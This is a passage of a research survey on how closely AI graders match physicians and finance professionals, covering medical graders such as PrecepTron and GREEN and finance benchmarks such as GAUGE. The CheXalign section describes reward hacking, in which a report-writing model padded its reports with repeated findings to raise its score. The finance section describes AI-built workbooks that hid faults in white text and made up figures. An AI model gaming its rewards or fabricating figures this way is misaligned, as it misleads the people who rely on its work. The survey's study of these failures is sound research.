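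The jury was harsher than the panels by about 0.9 to 1.3 points but ranked the diagnoses in a broadly similar order. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order, was 0.68 for accuracy and 0.52 for safety. Weighted kappa, which also penalizes differences in the scores but counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.44 and 0.33. The researchers then calibrated the jury by fitting a curve that converts each grader's scores to the panels' scale. This removed the harshness and raised kappa to 0.54 for accuracy but only 0.36 for safety, and it left the order almost unchanged. Calibration may therefore do little for a training loop that compares answers within a group, since a uniform penalty does not affect those comparisons and the ranking errors would remain.

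The study's most encouraging result is that the jury seriously overrated the safety of dangerous diagnoses less often than a second set of physician panels did. Rouillard and colleagues looked at diagnoses that the first panels had scored 1 or 2 for safety. The jury scored these at least three points higher 4.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the second panels. But the second panels re-scored only 30 diagnoses, so their rate can represent five errors at most. The confidence intervals for their agreement with the first panels are also very wide, such as 0.07 to 0.67 for how they ranked the diagnoses by accuracy. The jury may well be more reliable than a second panel, but 30 diagnoses are too few to establish that.

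Using three graders did not remove the severe errors, because the graders tended to make them on the same diagnoses. Of the eight diagnoses on which at least one grader made a severe error, a majority made it on five. In one case, the panel considered a stroke riskier to mismanage because the patient was younger, but the researchers had not included the patient's age in the graders' instructions. In another, the panel mistakenly marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, which was listed.

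*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also found graders harsher than doctors. The benchmark uses patients' consultations with doctors at a Chinese internet hospital, including the photographs and test results that patients uploaded. A physician panel and three graders (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5) marked 1,797 criteria on replies to 200 cases. The physicians gave the replies 59.5% of the available points, while the graders gave 49.3% to 52.7%. The difference was mostly in credit for good content. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians much more closely on whether a reply contained a listed error. The grading instructions included "Be strict", which may account for some of the gap.

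Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 because kappa is unstable when most verdicts go the same way. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

chance agreement = 2 × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the average share of "met" verdicts. As verdicts become more lopsided, AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls while kappa's rises, so the two statistics can differ widely on the same verdicts. The HealthBench physicians' 77.5% raw agreement, for example, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, a macro F1 of about 0.68 and an AC1 of about 0.65. An AC1 of 0.82 in *MedRealMM* is therefore less impressive than a kappa of 0.82 would be.

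Some graders also have much higher kappas. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader agreed more closely with the majority of three physicians than individual physicians agreed with a standard set by their colleagues. The test covered 1,296 verdicts on answers from one model. Physicians agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.69. The researchers warn against treating the grader's higher figures on the evidence criteria as a sign of better judgment, because the standard itself was ambiguous.

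Breaking a judgment into smaller ones seems to bring graders closer to expert opinion. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two ways of grading AI health assistants with the verdicts of six experts. An overall score based on general principles agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.43, while a tree of yes-or-no criteria reached 0.79. Much of that agreement may be due to the criteria rather than the model.

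| Study | Human raters | Statistic | Grader with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | 186 physicians, usually two per example | Macro F1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| MedHELM | Clinicians from 14 specialties | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Rouillard and colleagues, accuracy scores | Panels of two physicians | Weighted kappa | 0.44 (0.54 calibrated) | 0.41 |
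| Zhou and colleagues | Physician panel | Gwet's AC1 | 0.81–0.83 | – |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Three physicians | Cohen's kappa | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| *RubricsTree* | Six experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | – |

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies rubric grading to a more complicated job. In its benchmark, PhysAssistBench, a model follows a physician's abbreviated requests, questions a simulated patient and searches hospital records over four turns, and a language model grades each turn. Eight trained annotators checked and corrected the material for all 1,296 turns, including the rubrics. They and a board-certified physician also rated the sessions' realism at an average of 4.37 out of 5, but none of these checks covered the grader's verdicts.

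### How thin the validation is

A second review, by Li and colleagues, covered 134 studies and had more favourable results. Median raw agreement with experts was 83% across 13 studies, median kappa was 0.78 across 10 studies, and median correlation was 0.69 across 13. The three medians come from mostly different studies of different tasks, so they don't describe one typical grader. They also come from a minority of the 134 studies, and researchers whose graders did badly may have been less likely to publish a figure.

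Graders usually agree with experts less on tasks that require more judgment, but some results don't fit this trend. As expected, graders matched experts on 89% of factual statements in hospital summaries and 73% of ratings of counselling replies. But the lowest raw agreement, 66%, was for matching biomedical terms to standard concepts, a narrow task with four possible labels. This suggests that fine distinctions can be as hard for a grader as open-ended judgments.

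Small changes to a test can also have a large effect on measured agreement. One grader in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts but only 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts. Rouillard and colleagues also cite a study of clinical support in Rwanda in which the best graders matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria and did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

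Few studies test for such problems. In the review of 49 studies, 36 did no bias testing. Three tested whether the order of the answers affected the verdict, two tested for self-preference and one tested for a preference for longer answers. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only five studies had 20 or more. Some experts were graduate students, and six studies did not give their experts' credentials.

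Only three of the 49 studies used a grader for training, so most of these agreement figures are for answers that didn't come from a model trained on that grader's scores. None of the 49 tested whether the grader's scores were calibrated to the severity of a case. Li and colleagues also list emergency medicine and pediatrics among the neglected specialties.

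## Graders fine-tuned on clinicians' judgments

The fullest test of fine-tuning a medical grader on clinicians' scores is PrecepTron, a 32-billion-parameter model that Buckley and colleagues released in September 2026.

To train and test it, they assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a dataset of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from seven studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The researchers tested graders on five tasks:

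- **NEJM cases** are diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An answer lists possible diagnoses and earns 0 to 5 points, with 5 for a list that includes the right one.
- **Landmark cases** have a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning, such as the evidence for and against each diagnosis.
- **Grey Matters cases** ask how to manage a patient.
- **NEJM Healer** covers consultation notes.
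- **Emergency cases** come from real patients at a Boston hospital.

### Training on a few cases

Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, to produce the physicians' score when given the rubric and an answer. They used between 2 and 46 cases per task. Two of the Landmark cases supplied 93 scored answers.

With so few examples, a model that can adjust all 32 billion of its internal numbers may simply memorize them. The researchers therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021 that leaves the original numbers alone and learns a small correction to them. A language model stores most of its numbers in large grids, or matrices. For each grid W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

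adjusted grid = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. PrecepTron uses a rank, r, of 16, so B would be 5,000 by 16 and A would be 16 by 5,000, a total of 160,000 numbers, or less than 1% of the number in W. The scaling factor α is 32, so multiplying by α/r doubles the correction. Buckley and colleagues suggest that LoRA and a short training run limit how much training can change the model, which would protect it from overfitting, but they did not test this against full fine-tuning.

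They trained a separate correction for each rubric. The NEJM and emergency cases share one because they use the same rubric.

Physicians gave mostly high scores, so a grader could do well in training by rarely giving a low one. To counter this, the researchers grouped the training answers by whether their scores fell in the low, middle or high third of the scale. They then repeated answers from the smaller groups until each group matched the largest or reached five times its original size. With 100 high, 30 middle and 10 low scores, for example, the middle group would grow to 100 and the low group to 50.

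This balancing step prevented the large fall in kappa on NEJM Healer described earlier. On the NEJM, Landmark and emergency cases, average agreement was two to four points higher without it, and kappa was about the same. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even if they are real, balancing seems worthwhile for a grader that has to recognize bad answers.

### PrecepTron's results

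In this study, the grader counts as agreeing with the physicians if its score differs from theirs by no more than one point on the NEJM and emergency cases, or by no more than 10% of full marks on the other tasks (just under two points on the Landmark rubric). The table gives agreement, followed in brackets by a weighted kappa, which penalizes large misses especially heavily.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Qwen3-32B, untuned | PrecepTron | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
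|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases | 92% (0.68) | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 87% (0.65) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) |
| Landmark cases | 67% (0.92) | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) |
| Grey Matters cases | 95% (0.90) | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 71% (0.86) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) |
| NEJM Healer | 77% (0.83) | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 75% (0.58) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) |
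| Emergency cases | 88% (0.66) | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 87% (0.72) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) |

Fine-tuning raised agreement on every task, by 4 to 15 points. PrecepTron also beat GPT-5 on every task by this measure. It runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so a hospital could use it without sending patient records to an outside company.

PrecepTron did less well on kappa. It equalled or beat the physicians' agreement on three tasks, but beat their kappa only on the NEJM cases. On the Grey Matters and emergency cases, all three proprietary models had higher kappas than PrecepTron. On the emergency cases, fine-tuning lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60 even though agreement rose. This could be due to a few more large misses, which can lower kappa more than many small improvements raise it and are also the most likely to matter in an emergency department.

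The comparison with physicians has two other weaknesses. The researchers compared PrecepTron with a reconciled or averaged score where one existed, but compared physicians with each other, which favours the grader. They also had only four Landmark cases and three Grey Matters cases left for testing, which supplied hundreds of scored answers but little evidence of how the grader would handle a new kind of patient.

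GPT-5 and Claude did so badly on the Landmark cases partly because they were harsh. On average, GPT-5 gave answers 59% of the available points and Claude gave 57%, while the physicians gave 74%. Since uniform harshness does little damage in a GRPO loop, the 30% and 28% may understate how useful these models would be as a source of rewards. But their harshness varied by task, and Claude was the harshest of the three on the NEJM cases and the most lenient on the emergency cases.

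Buckley and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning, by changing its prompt. Adding five scored examples, known as few-shot prompting, helped on some tasks but reduced agreement on NEJM Healer from 76% to 67%. Using GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions, reduced agreement on the Grey Matters cases from 72% to 63%. Neither method consistently beat the original prompt. The researchers did not try either method on the proprietary models, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning a small model works better than giving good examples to a large one.

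### Learning one panel's standard

PrecepTron learns to reproduce the scores of particular physicians, including any leniency. When Buckley and colleagues used it to regrade five published studies, it reproduced the studies' main findings, such as GPT-4 matching or outperforming physicians who had only conventional resources. This is good evidence that it learned the panels' standards, but it doesn't independently support the findings, because if a panel scored GPT-4 too highly, PrecepTron would too. The researchers suggest training another version on specialists' scores to see whether a study's conclusion changes.

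They then used PrecepTron for an experiment that would otherwise have required thousands of human verdicts. They gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case and had PrecepTron score its answers. The 50 NEJM cases were recent enough that GPT-5 could not have memorized them in its initial training. GPT-5 saw 50 or fewer tokens, or about 40 of a typical case's 1,080 words. It earned full credit on 42% of cases when it could list ten diagnoses, 14% when it could list three, and 12% when it could list one.

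One text, for example, stopped after "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", and GPT-5's first suggestion was the rare brain inflammation she had. Buckley and colleagues think that models match a few details to a typical patient and that the rubrics reward good guesses.

Lenient grading by PrecepTron explains some of the result, but the researchers do not think it explains all of it. One text described a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart-rhythm disorders. She actually had a fistula, an abnormal opening between her esophagus and the sac around her heart, after a procedure to treat an irregular heartbeat. PrecepTron gave GPT-5's list full marks. The researchers call this a borderline judgment that may reflect the leniency of the physician whose scores PrecepTron was trained on. Calling it borderline seems generous, since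 the list did not include a fistula.

The Landmark rubric has a different problem because it rewards well-organized reasoning. A grader can match physicians perfectly and still give high marks to a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points on all four cases from 50 or fewer tokens, sometimes without naming the right disease among its three leading diagnoses. For a woman with pernicious anemia, it listed an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression. Training with this rubric could lead a model to write organized guesses, and training with top-ten scoring could lead it to write longer lists.

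### A protocol for new tasks

Buckley and colleagues offer a protocol for building a grader for a new clinical task. Developers first settle the rubric and have at least two physicians score 50 to 100 answers from a handful of cases. The set should include both good and poor answers, since answers from a strong model alone would teach the grader little about failure. Developers then choose candidate graders, using a model that runs locally if patient data cannot leave the hospital.

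The next step is to test the candidates on cases they were not trained on. The researchers recommend comparing agreement and kappa with the physicians' own figures, reading some of the verdicts, and checking whether the grader favours long answers, AI-written answers or its own model family. If agreement is too low, they advise fine-tuning the grader rather than revising its instructions further. They also say a published study should report the grader's version, instructions, training data and agreement with physicians. They warn that validating a grader on someone else's task does not establish that it works on one's own.

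This protocol is for grading finished answers. Buckley and colleagues did not train any model against PrecepTron, so they did not test how well it grades a model that is being trained on its scores. A developer who wanted to use it for rewards would need physicians to score new answers as training progressed.

### When a stronger model needs no fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is not always the best way to match clinicians' judgments. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for grading AI summaries of patient records. Seven physicians had scored 200 summaries on nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization. The researchers used 160 summaries for training and 40 for testing.

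The best grader was o3-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model given five scored examples and no fine-tuning. Its intraclass correlation with the physicians was 0.82. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but only from 0.73 to 0.75 for the larger Mixtral 8×22B.

Most of Llama's improvement came from a second stage of training called direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. To teach the grader not to be too lenient, Croxford and colleagues paired the physicians' median scores, which were preferred, with the same scores raised by one point. Training Llama only to copy the physicians' scores had raised its correlation only to 0.36.

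These results are compatible with PrecepTron's. Fine-tuning seems to help most when a model starts far from the physicians' standard, and Mixtral and o3-mini were already fairly close. The scoring instrument may also have helped, because Croxford and colleagues had defined each quality and score in detail. They did not fine-tune o3-mini, so it might have improved further. An o3-mini evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician's took ten minutes and cost an estimated $50.

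Their correlation measures consistency rather than absolute agreement, so it does not reflect o3-mini's slightly higher scores. The model typically gave the same score as the physicians or one point more.

### Fine-tuning without clinicians' scores

MedVAL, a method for checking AI-written medical text against its source, uses physicians to define the risk levels but not to label the training data. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, had GPT-4o write a clean version of each text and a version with deliberate errors. The errors had an intended severity of 0 (no risk), 0.33 (low), 0.67 (moderate) or 1 (high). GPT-4o then rated both versions, and the researchers kept a pair for training if its consistency was at least 0.9:

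consistency = 1 − [c² + (e − d)² + (e − c − d)²] / 6

Here d is the intended severity, c is the rating of the clean version and e is the rating of the version with errors. The filter removes large disagreements but allows smaller ones. If GPT-4o rates the clean version correctly but rates an error of intended moderate risk as low risk, the consistency is about 0.96 and the filter keeps the pair. Yet under the physicians' definitions, low risk is acceptable and moderate risk is potentially unsafe. GPT-4o's ratings are also the training labels, so the fine-tuned grader learns GPT-4o's judgment of risk rather than a physician's.

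Twelve physicians tested the method by rating 840 outputs. For the choice between safe and unsafe, fine-tuning raised the average F1 score of five models from 66% to 83%. Most of that gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, which improved from 15% to 81%. The average for the other four models rose only from about 79% to 83%.

Fine-tuning also had a mixed effect on false passes. It reduced them greatly for the two Llama models and modestly for GPT-4o Mini, but GPT-4o passed 20.8% of unsafe outputs after fine-tuning, up from 16.5%. GPT-4o did become better at recognizing safe text, and its F1 score hardly changed.

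Aali and colleagues also report that, on the 90 outputs that several physicians had rated, GPT-4o was no worse than a single physician, within a margin of five F1 points. The errors in the test came largely from the same kind of instructions as those in the training data, so errors that a model makes on its own might be harder to catch.

### A radiology grader used in training

GREEN, a grader for chest X-ray reports, offers a rare test of what happens when developers train a model on a specialized clinical grader's scores. It compares an AI-written report with a radiologist's report on the same X-ray, counts the findings that match and the clinically significant errors, and calculates:

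GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GREEN, a model of about 7 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of reports. GPT-4 produced the error counts used for training, so GREEN, like MedVAL, learned from another model. They compared GREEN with six radiologists on 200 pairs. Its count of significant errors differed from each radiologist's by 1.02 on average, while the radiologists differed from one another by 0.83. That is fairly close, but the test did not include reports from models trained on GREEN's scores.

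In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used those scores to train CheXagent, a model that writes reports from X-rays. For each of about 80,000 training examples, CheXagent wrote four reports and GREEN scored them against the radiologist's report. The researchers paired the highest-scoring report, labeled as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, labeled as rejected, and trained CheXagent on these pairs with DPO and four related methods.

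When Hein and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the DPO model's average report grew from 56 words to 140. The radiologists' reports averaged 58 words. Most of the added text repeated earlier statements, exactly or in slightly different words. Hein and colleagues conclude that this was very likely reward hacking.

Under the formula, repeating findings could raise a report's score. A report with three matched findings and three significant errors scores 0.50. If GREEN counts two repeated findings as new matches, the score rises to 5/8, or about 0.63, although the report still contains every error. The problem was hard to foresee from the training data, since the preferred reports were only 7% longer than the rejected ones. Training amplified this difference, making reports two and a half times as long.

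To correct for length, Hein and colleagues divided the GREEN score of any report longer than the radiologist's by the ratio of the two lengths, so a report twice as long would lose half its score. They used the corrected score to choose new training settings but kept the same preference pairs, and the average length of the DPO model's reports fell to 69 words.

With the new settings, training raised the model's average score on a separate measure, CheXbert, from 47.9 to 51.4. CheXbert is software that checks reports for 14 labels such as pneumonia and fractures. However, training on BERTScore, a general-purpose measure of text similarity, raised the CheXbert score to 53.7. Hein and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may explain why the specialized grader did worse.

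A newer model, CheXagent-2, did not clearly show the same problem. Its reports grew from 47 words to 61, close to the radiologists' average, and GREEN was a slightly better source of preferences than BERTScore. A radiologist reviewed three cases and found that training had corrected some errors, such as missed fluid around the lungs, but three cases are too few to show whether the reports became safer.

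This was also a milder test than a repeated training loop. GREEN scored the training reports once, before training, and its scores had no other effect on the model except through the choice of settings. In a loop, GREEN would have scored the longer reports too and could have rewarded further repetition.

Cost is one reason to use simpler rewards. *EditGRPO* (2025) describes GREEN as closer to human judgment than other measures but much slower and more expensive. *RadEval* (2025) introduced a smaller version of GREEN that takes two to three seconds per report and also covers CT, MRI and ultrasound.

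Another option is to keep GREEN out of the rewards and use it as a check. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a chest X-ray model with GRPO, using RadCliQ, a combination of simpler measures, as the reward. The model's GREEN score rose from 29.1 to 32.7 out of 100, although the training didn't reward it directly. When they instead rewarded RadGraph-F1, which compares the medical terms in two reports, only that measure improved and the reports became very short.

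A newer grader avoids GREEN's weakness by counting only errors, so repeating a correct finding does not raise the score. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model, with examples that radiologists had reviewed. The grader extracts the findings from each report, matches them and grades the differences in separate steps. Radiologists who audited its decisions on 60 studies confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted. Although it was not fine-tuned, it agreed with radiologists more closely than earlier published measures did.

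An error count could still be a risky reward. Corbière and colleagues found that reports from most models for CT scans contained a greater number of significant errors than a standard "normal" report written without looking at the scan. A model trained only to reduce that count could learn to call most scans normal.

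## How closely general-purpose graders match finance professionals

Researchers have tested general-purpose graders on written answers to professional finance questions and on spreadsheets that take a professional a day or more to build. The spreadsheets are harder to grade, and it is unclear whether one expert's answer can serve as the standard for them.

### Written answers

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 600 finance questions and 500 legal ones from 182 professionals. One question was how a bank could keep its liquid assets above the regulatory minimum during a market shock without being forced to sell. The professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question and gave negative weights to errors.

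To choose a grader, the researchers had two experts and three language models mark answers to 101 of the questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at an average kappa of 0.605, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.589. The cheaper o4-mini did about as well as GPT-4.1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, at 0.535.

However, the experts had a slightly higher macro F1 than GPT-4.1, 0.813 against 0.802. That score is inconsistent with the experts' reported kappa. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa cannot be lower than twice the macro F1 minus 1, so a macro F1 of 0.813 implies a kappa of at least 0.625. Either the researchers calculated the two figures on different verdicts or one figure is wrong. GPT-4.1 probably came close to the experts' level without exceeding it. The study pools finance and law, so it doesn't show how well any grader did on finance alone.

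*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports finance results separately. Its tasks call for reports of several pages, such as a memo on how an organization that funds vaccines raises money from bond investors. In finance, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.71 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.72. Across all four fields in the benchmark (finance, physics, chemistry and consulting), they had 0.76 and 0.79.

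Stronger models were no better at grading the finance reports. GPT-5, set to reason at length, had a macro F1 of 0.69, and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 0.70. In physics, GPT-5 had 0.90 and Llama had 0.76. The difficulty in finance therefore probably lies more in the criteria or the experts' labels than in the graders' reasoning. The human raters agreed very closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.91, but that figure covers all four fields, and agreement in finance could be lower. The finance results also rest on only about ten tasks, because the researchers kept half of their data private.

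*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of three general-purpose graders on *CNFinBench*, a benchmark of Chinese financial tasks. Three finance experts independently rated 10% of the open-ended samples, and their average kappa with the graders was 0.74. Independence matters because seeing a grader's verdict first may anchor an expert and inflate agreement. The average kappa covers tasks as different as rewriting research reports and applying anti-money-laundering rules, so it is weak evidence of agreement on investment judgment in particular.

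### Spreadsheets

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with another benchmark, tested a grader on much longer work. The researchers, most of them at Kensho and S&P Global, wrote 25 tasks that each require a complete financial model in a spreadsheet, such as a valuation or a plan for a debt-funded takeover. Finance professionals completed ten of the tasks and spent an average of 18 hours on each.

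The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two professional tools, one for searching company filings and one for reading spreadsheets. In one version of the test, it gave each workbook a single score from 0 to 100, following a short guideline written by someone without financial expertise. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the human graders' scores, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. With a detailed rubric written by a finance professional, the correlation was 0.63. The rubric added both structure and financial knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more.

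Even 0.63 is well below the 0.97 correlation between the human graders' scores and the lead expert's. Most of these graders were not senior professionals, though. Trained data annotators with finance degrees graded the AI-built workbooks, guided by an analyst who checked their scorecards, and a finance expert graded the human-built ones. The shared guidance may explain some of the close agreement. All of these correlations are also imprecise, because there were human grades for only ten tasks.

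The AI grader scored AI-built workbooks too high, whereas several of the medical graders scored lower than doctors did. Human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6 59% and 61% on two company valuations, while the AI grader gave it an average of 92% on the full set of five. The sets differ, but Krumdick and colleagues also found consistent overscoring when they compared the grader with people directly. They left Sonnet 4.6's own workbooks out of one analysis because of self-preference.

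A grader that was too generous or too harsh by the same amount on every workbook would do little damage in a GRPO loop, but one that was more generous to workbooks that hid their faults well would be dangerous. One AI-built workbook used about 88 hidden rows of white text to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a built-in function. Others had balance sheets that balanced only because the model had made up a figure. If a grader accepted the made-up figure, training would teach the model to make up more.

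### One analyst as the answer key

A rubric or a model answer usually reflects one expert's view of a company. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is a fair standard by grading analysts against one another. Their dataset contained 1,001 valuation workbooks that analysts had built for commercial work, including 137 on 65 companies each covered by two or three analysts. They used one analyst's workbook as the answer key and counted how many of another analyst's figures fell within a set tolerance.

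The median score was 0.33, and 93% of the 108 comparisons scored below 0.70. With every tolerance widened to four times its normal size, a third of them still scored below 0.70.

| Figure | Pairs within the normal tolerance | Pairs within three times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66% | 90% |
| Revenue in the first forecast year | 47% | 60% |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Long-term growth rate | 27% | 47% |
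| Implied share price | 24% | 53% |
| Discount rate | 13% | 56% |

The discount rate here is the weighted average cost of capital, or the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. Two analysts' rates for the same company typically differed by about 1.5 percentage points. That sounds small, but a simple formula for a company whose cash grows at a constant rate forever shows how much it matters:

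value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate)

If a company will generate $100 million in cash next year and that amount grows by 3% a year, a discount rate of 8% makes the company worth $2 billion. A rate of 9.5% makes it worth about $1.54 billion, or 23% less. The median difference between the analysts' share prices was similar, at 25%.

Lu and colleagues argue that analysts agree less on figures that depend more on judgment. The table broadly supports this, although the exact order of the figures depends on the tolerances. Agreement is lowest on the discount rate at the normal tolerance of half a percentage point, but lowest on the long-term growth rate when the tolerance is tripled.

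Professional judgment also doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Anyone can look up the risk-free rate, yet a third of pairs did not match on it, which suggests that some analysts worked at different times or used different definitions. Restricting the comparison to workbooks based on the same fiscal year left the median at 0.33, but interest rates and share prices also move within a year. Some analysts may also have been wrong, though the comparison cannot show which ones.

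A grader that uses a single analyst's figures as its answer key would mark down a good deal of competent work. If used in training, it would train the model to reproduce that analyst's opinions.

### Ranges instead of answers

Lu and colleagues built a benchmark called GAUGE to avoid this problem. In each of its 196 tasks, a model receives three years of a company's accounts and produces a valuation workbook, a short investment memo and a list of its assumptions with their sources. The scoring covers 56 items and uses a different method for each kind:

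- Code checks 29 items that have a definite answer, such as whether the cash flow statement matches the balance sheet.
- Numerical rules cover four items that depend on judgment, including the discount rate, mostly by comparing them with professional practice.
- Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose grader with a written rubric, scores the other 23, such as whether the revenue forecast follows from the company's real business drivers. It votes five times on each item, and the software takes the majority.

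An item earns 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work, and the software averages these into a total. Any of eight structural failures caps that total. A balance sheet that does not balance limits the score to 40, and a forecast that uses information from after the valuation date limits it to 35. One workbook passed 96% of its items, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years. Its average was 60 points, which the cap reduced to 40. Caps suit financial models because one broken link can make every later figure meaningless.

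For the discount rate, the software starts with the rate in an analyst's workbook and allows 3.74 percentage points on either side, a gap that only about a tenth of analyst pairs exceeded. It then excludes any rates outside the usual range for the company's industry. An analyst's rate of 9% would give a range of about 5.3% to 12.7% before the industry limits apply. Under the formula above, the same company would be valued at $4.4 billion at the lowest of these rates and $1.0 billion at the highest. A range this wide allows for disagreement among analysts, but it is a weak test of whether a model has analyzed the company.

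The researchers measured this trade-off on workbooks they had not used to set the ranges. The industry ranges included 81% of the analysts' real figures. When the researchers shifted each figure by twice the typical disagreement between analysts, which is about three percentage points for a discount rate, 66% of the altered figures fell outside the ranges.

GAUGE still relies partly on a single analyst. It compares the forecast profit margin with the margin in one analyst's workbook and gives full credit only if the two differ by no more than 1.5 percentage points or 8% of the analyst's figure, whichever is larger. The discount-rate range also starts from one analyst's figure.

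### People, a second grader and fine-tuning

If GAUGE measures skill in valuation, experienced people should do better on it. Lu and colleagues had 55 people each attempt three of the tasks, without the 30-minute limit that applied to the AI models.

| Group | People | Average score | Mechanical items passed | Judgment items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 12 | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% |
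| Junior analysts | 18 | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Finance students | 25 | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best of 24 models | – | 53.4 | 93% | 78% |

The groups ranked in the expected order, and the weakest senior analyst outscored the strongest junior one. Senior analysts did almost as well on judgment as on mechanics, while all 24 AI models did worse on judgment, by a median of 26 points.

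But the senior analysts' average score of 88.3 is higher than the published scoring rules allow. The code checks can earn at most 60 points each, so a flawless workbook would score about 79 if all 56 items applied. Leaving out items that don't apply to a company can raise this maximum, but not to 88.3. Claude Fable 5 also passed more items of both kinds than the junior analysts and triggered far fewer caps, yet it scored 12.6 points lower. The researchers may have scored people on a different scale from the models. The order of the three human groups is still useful evidence, but the claim that the best model falls between students and junior analysts is doubtful until someone explains these discrepancies.

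Three experts labelled 460 of the items that Claude Opus 4.8 had scored. The grader matched their consensus on 86.7% of the items (weighted kappa 0.81), nearly as often as the experts matched one another (89.4%, kappa 0.85). As in medicine, the grader's agreement with the experts fell as the items required more judgment, from 91% for nearly mechanical ones to 83% for valuation. On valuation items, it scored too high 9.3% of the time and too low 7.8%. Lu and colleagues received only summary statistics from this audit, so they could not examine the individual errors.

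They also replaced the grader with GPT-5.6-sol on 96 workbooks from eight AI models. The two graders gave the same score on 73.5% of items, and GPT-5.6-sol's scores were about five points lower overall. The gap was about the same for its own model family as for the others. Both graders ranked Claude Fable 5 first, and they disagreed on the order of only two of the 28 possible pairs of models, a rank correlation of 0.857.

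This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend much on the choice of grader, but weaker support for using either grader in training. A ranking averages many verdicts, so individual errors tend to cancel out, whereas a training loop compares a few attempts at one task. The two graders gave different scores on about one item in four, so they could easily score different attempts highest.

Lu and colleagues tried a simple form of training. They set aside 200 companies, had a model attempt valuations of them, and selected 146 of the attempts for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored 8.4 points higher on valuation but 4.9 points lower on its assumptions. Its overall score did not clearly improve, changing by −0.8 points (confidence interval −3.6 to +2.0).

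The gains were mostly on items that the numerical rules score. The researchers also raised a model's score on valuation judgment by 4.0 points without any fine-tuning, by giving it tables of typical figures for each industry. Both results suggest that the model learned which numbers professionals use without learning how to derive them for a particular company. Checking whether a number falls within a range can't detect this difference, because a round number from the middle of the industry range can earn full marks without any analysis. Among the AI models' discount rates, 40% were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% of the analysts' rates.

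### What a rubric can miss

High agreement on a rubric shows that the grader and the experts read the criteria the same way, but not that the criteria reward sound financial judgment. For the question about the bank's liquid assets, one of the most heavily weighted criteria in PRBench requires at least three numerical early-warning triggers. A grader and an expert can agree perfectly that an answer meets this criterion, even if the thresholds are so low that the warning would come too late. Unless another criterion covers the thresholds, the answer still gets full credit for these useless triggers.

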